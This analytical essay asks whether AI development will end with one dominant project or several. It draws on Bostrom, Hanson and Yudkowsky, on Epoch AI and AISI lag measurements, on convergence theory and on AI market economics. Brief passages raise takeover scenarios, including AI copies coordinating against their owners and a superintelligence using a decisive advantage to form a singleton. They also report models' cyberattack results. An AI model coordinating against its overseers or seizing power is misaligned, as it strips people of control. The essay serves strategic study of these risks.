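# One Leading AI Project or Several, and Whether Rivals Could Be Stopped

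## What it means for AI development to have one leader or several

Several companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. One project may get so far ahead that the rest no longer matter, or several may succeed at about the same time with similarly capable systems. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have argued since at least the mid-2000s about which outcome is more likely, and also disagree about which would be worse.

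In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger of a single leader. When one state in a divided world goes badly wrong, its competitors may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and its reformers can look to better-run countries as a model. A world with one decision-maker at the top would lack these remedies.

When there are several leaders, competition may lead developers to skip safety work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) imagined a developer whose system already works but needs six more months of work on its controls. The developer can take that time if it has no close rival, but otherwise it may lose the lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the work. The danger may also continue after the race, because if some technology makes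 destruction easy and protection difficult, each additional independent actor who has it increases the chance that someone uses it. A policy that reduces the number of projects may therefore lower the risk of a careless race but raise the risk of a winner whom nobody can check.

### Basic terms

A frontier project is a company, state program or other organization that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its lead over a follower, or the follower's lag, is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

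Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom classified takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Much of his case depends on what he called the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

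The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of international relations. Leo and Pablo (2021), in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on polarity, explain that scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether the world has one, two or more than two centers of power, but that some writers call any system with more than one center multipolar. Writers on AI mostly follow the looser usage. In a unipolar outcome, one dominant project or system shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome, several of comparable power do. The reading group's later notes, *Superintelligence 17*, define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. That definition covers both a world with two AI powers and one with ten thousand, although a bargain would probably be easier to reach between two.

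Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his 2005 note, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. His 2014 book, as Katja Grace (2014) summarizes it in *Superintelligence 7*, instead defines a singleton as a global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

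A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers favor one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton may also contain many different people and groups who pursue their own aims, as a liberal state does. For this reason, Bostrom separated the question of a singleton from the question of whether a small group captures the future. A person can consistently want a singleton while opposing capture by a small group.

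### What exactly to count

The number of leaders in AI development can mean the number of developers, AI systems, or centers of power, and these numbers often differ. A center of power is a person, body or system that can act on its own decisions without anyone's permission.

| Case | Developers | AI systems | Independent centers of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of copies of one model | One | Thousands, nearly identical | One if the developer controls every copy; many if separate owners do |
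| Several firms that answer to one government | Several | Several | One, so far as the government really commands them |
| One firm with competing teams | One | Several | One, while management can shut any team down |
| A leader two months ahead of four others | Five | At least five | Five now, possibly one later |

Grace points out that all the instances of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different parties might control them. She considers this kind of divided control the usual outcome for a new technology. For example, a company might sell its AI to many organizations and adapt each version to the buyer's goals. The AI would then be everywhere, acting on behalf of much of society.

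Having many owners offers less protection against a malfunction. Bostrom warned that copies of one template may all contain the same flaw. Open development could spread the flaw further by making it easier for laboratories to reuse one another's code. Advanced AIs might also find ways to coordinate that people lack. If the copies acted together against their owners' wishes, they would form a single center of power, even with thousands of separate owners.

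When several firms operate under one government, the number of developers overstates the number of centers of control. Bostrom's book distinguishes the size of the group that works on a project from the size of the group that controls it. According to Grace's summary, he also expects that large powers may monitor projects or take them over if they foresee an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do most AI research). Ordinary regulation does not amount to such control, because a firm that pays its taxes and obeys safety law still chooses its own aims. It is harder to determine whether the government could halt or redirect the project over its owners' objections, and the answer could change as the firm's systems become more capable.

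The number of developers can also fall while rival states remain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging American projects, which would pool their computing power and could widen the American lead over China. The United States would then have one developer instead of several, but it would still be competing with China.

A firm with competing teams resembles a small singleton, because the teams are real rivals under one authority. Bostrom suggested that if having many AIs helps keep them under control, one developer might arrange this better than many could, since it can make the AIs equally strong. But he also pointed out that a developer has a reason to give all its AIs the same goals, since giving any of them goals other than its own works against its interests. Competing teams within one firm may catch each other's technical errors, but they provide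 little protection against the management that directs them all.

When one project leads four close followers, the outcome is still open because the size of the lead depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and capability, on some agreed measure, doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every year, the leader is about 12 percent more capable than a follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every week, roughly 400 times. According to Grace, Bostrom made the related point that in an accelerating takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

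### The dispute in outline

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made an early argument for one winner in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He described a possible "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on what the first sufficiently intelligent machine is like. He reasoned that such a machine might need only a short time, by human standards, to build molecular nanotechnology or some other fast means of acting on the physical world.

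The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and in 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued the matter at length on the blog they then shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book. Hanson holds that "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks by having many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would have to beat it at improving thousands of parts. According to Grace, Hanson framed the debate as being about whether any change in a system's overall design, or architecture, has a very large effect. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a change that had such an effect, compared with other reasonable designs.

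That experience is weak evidence now, because it ended about two decades before Bostrom's book and well before neural networks came to dominate the field. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made a large difference, which counts against Hanson's view of architecture. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and other laboratories adopted it, which fits his picture of progress spread across many groups.

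The position in Bostrom's book was closer to Yudkowsky's. According to Grace's summary, the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff takes only days or weeks, the first project could complete it before the second begins, and might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered in a guest contribution to Grace's notes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. He argued that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the tool makes up for the difference in size, and that the group will usually do better to sell or lease the tool. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in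 productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely.

The estimate depends heavily on the budget. By the same calculation, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. They therefore disagree mainly about how abrupt the change will be.

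An example in *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. The time saved speeds up the company's next improvements by only about 0.05 percent. An AI that did most of a laboratory's research would produce much stronger feedback. Hanson doubts that one project could get that feedback while its rivals went without it.

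### Four claims behind a one-project forecast

A forecast that one project will pull ahead and dominate needs four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. A lead arises. This may not happen if all developers use the same published algorithms. The remaining differences would then come mainly from computing power and data, and Bostrom thought a single firm less likely to corner the world's computing power than to make a critical algorithmic discovery.

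2. The lead lasts. Ideas spread, and governments may regulate the leader or confiscate its gains. Grace adds that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

3. The lead turns into power. A better system does not by itself bring command of armies or territory. Christiano thought that states would sooner seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than let such a firm take the world's resources without serious repercussions. Grace's own example is the lone inventor of writing, who held something that could speed up further invention and still should probably not have hoarded it for a solitary power grab.

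4. The leader uses that power to stop rivals. It may decline to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the magazine Dialogue Review recounts serious discussion at the time of threatening a first strike and, if necessary, carrying one out. The Soviet Union nevertheless built its bomb. The case is not a clean one, because a participant in Grace's reading group doubted that the few early bombs could have defeated a country that had survived the German invasion. If he was right, the third claim failed before the fourth came into play. Bostrom, for his part, expected a superintelligence with a decisive advantage to be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

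The probability of the whole sequence is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(one project dominates) = P(lead) × P(lead lasts, given a lead) × P(power, given a lasting lead) × P(use against rivals, given power)

If the four conditions were independent and each had a probability of 70 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that all four hold would be about 24 percent. But they are related. For example, a takeoff of a few days would make both the second and third more likely, because rivals would have no time to copy the leader and governments would have no time to intervene.

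The sequence is only one way to reach a unipolar world. Evenly matched projects could also merge under a treaty, or a government could take over all of them. In 2005, Bostrom judged that Earth-originating life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He based this partly on the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to states and international bodies, which does not require any AI project to defeat the others. Early cooperation is an uncertain guide to the outcome. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's notes on collaboration, raises the possibility that if a singleton is the default outcome, little collaboration before the transition to an AI economy could lead to a singleton afterward, and more collaboration could lead away from one.

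## How far the followers lag, and whether they catch up

A forecast that one AI project will dominate assumes that a project will gain a lead and keep it, and measurements can test both claims. Most of the available comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

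### Leads among the top developers

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Leads have been much shorter since. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from that month through June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Because this count is by model, it overstates how often one developer overtook another. For example, o1 took first place from o1-mini, which was also an OpenAI model, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In the scores behind Epoch AI's count, OpenAI models also held first place from June 10, 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. OpenAI regained first place 23 days later and still had the highest score in June 2026. OpenAI was ahead for almost the whole year, though usually by very little. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5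 that June, it scored 161.0, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

A gap in points becomes a gap in time when we divide it by the pace of progress:

lag in years = gap in points ÷ points gained per year

The top score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so a follower 2 points behind lags by about seven weeks. Anthropic's 0.3-point gap in June 2026 corresponds to about a week. This conversion assumes that the follower will improve as fast as the frontier did.

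The leading models were just as close at the end of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored a record 174 on the ECI, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi noted that Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In early December, Zvi still described Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept working mostly with the older Claude Opus 5.5.

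OpenAI matched Anthropic's record after eight days. No company can build a frontier model that quickly, so both must have been developing their models at the same time. Short gaps between the top developers are therefore mostly evidence of parallel work, not of how long a rival needs to copy a new model. This affects how long a lead could last if the leader became secretive, because secrecy would hinder a company that depends on imitation more than it would hinder one already running a similar program of its own.

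### Followers in China and followers with open weights

The lag is longer for Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Scores from mid-2026 fit that average. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored 153.2, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. It was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or six to seven months of progress at the usual pace.

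Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a separate group of followers. Many of the best come from China, but not all leading Chinese models are open. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max and its successor, Qwen4-Max, but has not released the weights of either.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. An earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI measured the lag by looking back to the most recent leading model that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available. To allow for error, it recomputed the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored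 higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

The 5 percent rule favors the follower. Epoch AI notes that the lag grows to six months if the open model's main estimate has to exceed the older leader's. The average gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is more than six months of progress at 14 to 15 points a year. We think "about half a year" is a fairer summary than the headline figure of four months.

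A general index can hide larger gaps in particular fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared open and closed models on hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute used two kinds of test:

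- On 70 short tasks, each calling for a specific skill such as finding or exploiting a software flaw, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched one from five months before.
- On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

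AISI has fewer tests of this kind, so it treats the network attack as weaker evidence. A model with the hacking skill may also stall because it cannot plan over many steps. Still, the follower's lag was longer on the more demanding work.

The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. One test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scored how far each model got toward a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and the two open-weight models in none. In the simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the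 leading US models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten attempts.

These scores are compatible with a lag of a few months, though they look much worse for the followers. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After such a jump, a follower with an ordinary lag of several months will be far behind until it makes the jump too. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make that jump.

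One test suggests that they have started to. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each. It worked backward from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. The two browser tests differ too much to calculate a lag from them.

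### What the measured gaps miss

The ECI is least precise where the contest for the lead is closest. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158.4 to 170.3, a range of almost 12 points, or about ten months of progress. Rankings are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because two models that took the same tests share part of the error, but they still change when scores are revised. When Epoch AI compared open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, enough to have led for two weeks in February and March 2026. In the later scores used to count leading models, it had fallen to 155.1 and had never led. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would become longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

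The November score of 174 needs similar caution. Compared with GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 in April, it would mean a gain of almost 13 points in under seven months, well above the earlier pace. But the two scores may not be comparable, because Epoch AI also changed how it estimates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). If the pace has risen to about 23 points a year, an 8-point gap now equals four months of progress instead of more than six.

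Unreleased models are probably a bigger problem. The index covers only models with enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models at once. If the public record shows a four-month lag, the true lag is seven months. Among the top companies, this error could go in either direction, because each may be holding back a model. An outsider cannot rule out that one of them is already well ahead.

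Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. This may also make them look closer to the leading models than they are. AISI's estimate, on the other hand, may overstate the gap, since the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

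Finally, these studies measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need the same time to reach the leader's current level only if it moves at the pace the leader did. An obstacle that appeared last month would not yet show in the measured lag.

### Why followers catch up

Followers benefit from most of what the leader and everyone else learn. In its table, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly a quarter as many, and scored 22 points higher. Better algorithms and data account for the difference, and many of these are public, as the transformer was.

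Hardware also gets cheaper for everyone, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls even faster. An Epoch AI report, summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The ability of slightly older models is already much cheaper. At list prices, one full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

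Open weights limit how far behind anyone with enough hardware can be. A company or government that has never trained a large model can download one that is about half a year behind the frontier, run it privately and adapt it, and the developer cannot take it back. But running a downloaded model is easier than building its successor, and a user who relies on other people's releases will fall behind if the releases stop.

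Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and uses them as training material. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, as The Decoder reports. (He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia chips that fall under US export controls.)

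According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little such help, and a model trained on it might do well on general benchmarks but badly at exploiting software. This is plausible, but we do not think the scores are strong evidence, because GLM-5.2 scored even lower on the same test and the US jump of April 2026 would have left any follower with an ordinary lag far behind.

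A leader can limit distillation, because a follower can only copy what the leader's model will show it. In a few fields, companies restrict this by filtering dangerous requests and limiting who may buy. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, only to organizations it has verified, according to TecAdmin. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. The companies present these restrictions as precautions against misuse, but the restrictions also keep the outputs from anyone who wants to copy them. General skills such as programming are much harder to protect, because they are what the companies sell.

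Distillation by itself brings a follower toward the leader and not past it. It also depends on the leader's decision to offer its best model to the public. A leader that kept its strongest system for its own use would shut off distillation completely, though rivals could still use published research and cheaper hardware. (They might also steal the model's weights.)

### Whether gaps must close in the long run

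Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best models, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. Their argument uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate computing power to a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The formula is

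L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data), and L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With this exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining loss above L₀, so early increases reduce the loss much more than later ones.

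Three growth rates then determine the gap. Hardware per dollar improves by a factor g_h of 1.4 a year, and algorithms by a factor g_a of 2.8. Both developers benefit from these. The leader also increases its spending by a factor g_i of about 3.6 a year, while the follower's budget stays at $1,000. The follower's effective compute thus grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. The difference in loss after t years is

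ΔL(t) = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_i·g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute both start with. Both terms shrink toward zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so the gap first widens and then closes. With the values above, it is widest after a little over three years. This timing is sensitive to α: with the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues get a peak at about ten years. The eventual convergence does not depend on the choice.

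Gundlach and colleagues' data support the argument only in part. On a general knowledge test, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) steadily closed the gap with the best model at any price. But that comparison covers what customers can use, and a rich company may have trained the cheaper model. To compare developers, the researchers had to use model size as a rough substitute for training compute, and by that measure the gap looked constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

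Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up with an overlapping group of researchers, show that the result depends on how one measures performance. They consider measures P(C) that are smooth and never fall as compute rises. Such a measure is "meek" if, for any two growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A measure is "meek" if the gap between two developers disappears in the long run even though one side's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" otherwise. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum of 100 percent, is meek because both developers approach the same limit.

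A measure without an upper limit may or may not be meek. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, if its growth is regular enough, it is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C goes to zero. The logarithm of the leader's compute, b^t·C₀, is t·log b + log C₀, and the follower's is t·log a + log C₀. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches a fixed size above zero. Anything slower, such as the square root of log log C, is meek. Very few unlimited measures that people use grow this slowly.

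To see how much the choice matters, suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's grows threefold, both starting from one unit. For each, the loss above the floor is C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute.

| Years | Gap in log₁₀ of compute | Gap in ln ln of compute | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
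| 20 | 10.5 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The gap between the same two developers is widening on the first measure, constant on the second and, after about four years, narrowing on the third.

The lead in time keeps growing. After ten years, the follower has the compute the leader had about five years earlier, and it will need another eleven years to reach the leader's present amount. By then, its loss is close to the leader's only because both are near the floor.

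Measured lags have not grown in this way, and the likely reason is that real followers are not meek. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are also spending more. If a follower's compute remains a fixed fraction of the leader's, its lag stays constant:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If we assume a sevenfold difference and the fourteenfold yearly growth from Gundlach and colleagues, the lag comes to about nine months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. The compute figures are national totals, not the compute behind any one model, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the lag stays steady only while followers keep investing, and that it would start to grow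 for a follower whose funding stopped.

The theory also assumes that followers share in all progress in algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep some of its discoveries secret. In their framework, as long as public knowledge keeps growing at some exponential rate, this secrecy slows convergence but does not prevent it, though convergence could take decades. Gundlach and colleagues think models converge because they all learn to predict the same body of human text. They are uncertain whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these may acquire skills that the text does not contain. Many of today's leading models learn partly in these ways.

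### Which kind of measure suits power over rivals

The same ability can often be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. The first gives it tasks of a few hours and wants them done correctly. Success cannot exceed 100 percent, so she will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The second wants to hand over the longest job the AI can do reliably enough. Jobs can be any length, so he will always prefer the best model.

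They illustrate this with time horizons, which the testing organization METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that a fixed-budget developer moves along the same curve at about 55 percent of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these results:

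| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, leader | 96% | almost 100% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, follower | 69% | 97% |
| Time horizon, leader | 37 hours | about 14,000 hours |
| Time horizon, follower | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |

They call these stylized estimates, and recent models have improved faster than doubling every seven months. By 2033, the follower in this example can do nearly any one-hour task as well as the leader. But the leader can complete projects that would take one person seven years of full-time work, while the follower is limited to projects that would take less than two weeks.

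For power over rivals, we think measures without a limit are usually right, because rivals compete with each other and not against a fixed standard. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, but it still loses to a chess program on a much bigger computer. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of contests, the leader wins with probability γ_leader/(γ_leader + γ_follower), where γ is each side's strength. Suppose, for illustration, that strength grows only as the tenth root of compute. If the leader's compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's threefold, the leader wins 53 percent of contests after one year, 65 percent after five, 77 percent after ten and 92 percent after twenty, even though the gap in loss has almost vanished by then.

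A very small but reliable advantage may be enough for the leader to win each time when the winner takes everything, for instance when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional and say their definitions do not cover these rewards, because the outcome depends on both competitors at once.

In some important cases, however, a rival only needs to be good enough. Some dangerous abilities do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A follower that passes the threshold two years late still gains the dangerous ability. Similarly, a state that can reliably inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation does not need to match its opponent's arsenal to deter an attack. Better AI gives the opponent power over that state only if the opponent can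 disable the retaliation. In some contests, the weaker side can also force a draw. For example, if software could be made free of exploitable flaws, the leader would gain nothing from being better at finding flaws.

Cybersecurity today has features of both. A follower's model may be good enough to exploit known flaws, as GLM-5.3 was against users who had not yet received Firefox's repairs. Being first helps with flaws that are still unknown. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox that nobody had known about. Whoever has such a model some months before others can repair or exploit those flaws, and a rival that acquires the same ability later will find fewer left.

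Eventual convergence in loss also doesn't show how far followers lag in the years before it. In the tenfold and threefold example, the gap in loss is largest after about four years and is still bigger after ten years than after one. A leader that wanted to use its advantage against rivals could do so before they caught up.

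## How many developers the market can pay for

Followers have kept up with the leader partly by spending more every year, and they can continue only if somebody keeps funding them. If the cost of building a leading model rises faster than sales, some developers will drop out. This could leave only one developer, even if the last few were almost equally good.

### When one firm is the cheapest supplier

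A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Water supply is a common example, because a second set of pipes under the same street costs as much as the first and brings nobody any more water. The usual cause is economies of scale, which means that the average cost of a unit falls as a firm produces more. If a firm has a fixed cost F and each unit adds a cost c, then for q units

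average cost = F/q + c

Two firms that split the same customers each pay the fixed cost F, so together they spend 2F + cq instead of F + cq. Suppose training costs $100 billion a year and serving every customer costs another $50 billion. One developer would spend $150 billion, while two with equally good models would spend $250 billion.

Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. A model that checks computer code can also edit text and plan a holiday, so its developer can enter all three markets for little more than the cost of one training run.

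A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. This doesn't determine how many firms will exist, because customers may pay enough to keep two in business.

### Korinek and Vipra's argument

In the economics working paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that the market for large AI models may become concentrated, partly because training one has a high fixed cost. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs much less, and answering a request costs very little. One model also serves many industries, so there are large economies of scale and scope.

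The fixed cost has been growing quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years, and suggest this could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At that rate, starting from Gemini Ultra, compute for a leading system would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2031. Korinek and Vipra add that such growth must slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever.

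Newcomers also need inputs that are hard to get:

- **Compute.** Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most developers use), according to an estimate from February 2024.
- **Data.** High-quality public text is running out, and 79 percent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Large technology companies have private data of their own. Developers can partly replace scarce data with text that their models generate, but this takes more compute.
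- **Talent.** Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and skilled colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them.

Korinek and Vipra then ask whether the market could tip, as search and social networks did when one or a few companies took nearly all the users. They name four forces behind tipping: economies of scale and scope, network effects, learning from user data, and habit. Network effects are weak here, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. User data helps, but it isn't the main source of better models. Habit does protect the leader. The strongest of the four forces is probably scale, because as models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is growing too, and they leave open whether costs or expected profits will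 rise faster. (They also expect better models to speed up their developers' research, which could widen a lead.)

Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that also builds models could deny computing power to a rival developer or favor its own model in its office software. At the time, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was beginning to develop competing models.

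In the first draft, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI took most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. Users were expected to prefer the top developer's model to the fourth developer's only 57.7 percent of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. One year's market was a poor guide to the next, but the argument about fixed costs does not depend on any of these facts.

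### Revenue above twice the cost

The research group Forethought agrees that rising costs will reduce the number of projects but sees no reason it must fall to one. If revenue is more than twice the cost of training, a second developer can enter, take half the sales and still cover its costs. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicate spending. Forethought concedes that one project might still be cheaper in total. A market can be a natural monopoly and still have two firms, so Forethought's reply is compatible with most of what Korinek and Vipra argue.

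The rule needs to be stated more carefully. Suppose developers A and B each have a fixed cost of $100 billion a year, except in the last row of the table. Revenue is net of the cost of serving customers.

| Case | Total revenue | A earns | B earns | Who covers the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices hold, even split | $250 billion | $125 billion | $125 billion | Both |
| Prices hold, uneven split | $250 billion | $175 billion | $75 billion | Only A |
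| Prices fall, even split | $180 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion | Neither, until one leaves |
| Prices fall, B spends only $50 billion | $180 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion | Both |

With an even split and steady prices, the rule works. If price competition cuts total revenue to $180 billion, each developer loses $10 billion a year until one gives up, and the survivor can then raise its prices. An outsider might see the survivor's large profits and still stay away, because its own arrival would bring prices down again. The revenue that matters is therefore what remains after entry. If R(n) is total revenue when n equal developers compete, all of them survive only if

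R(n)/n ≥ F

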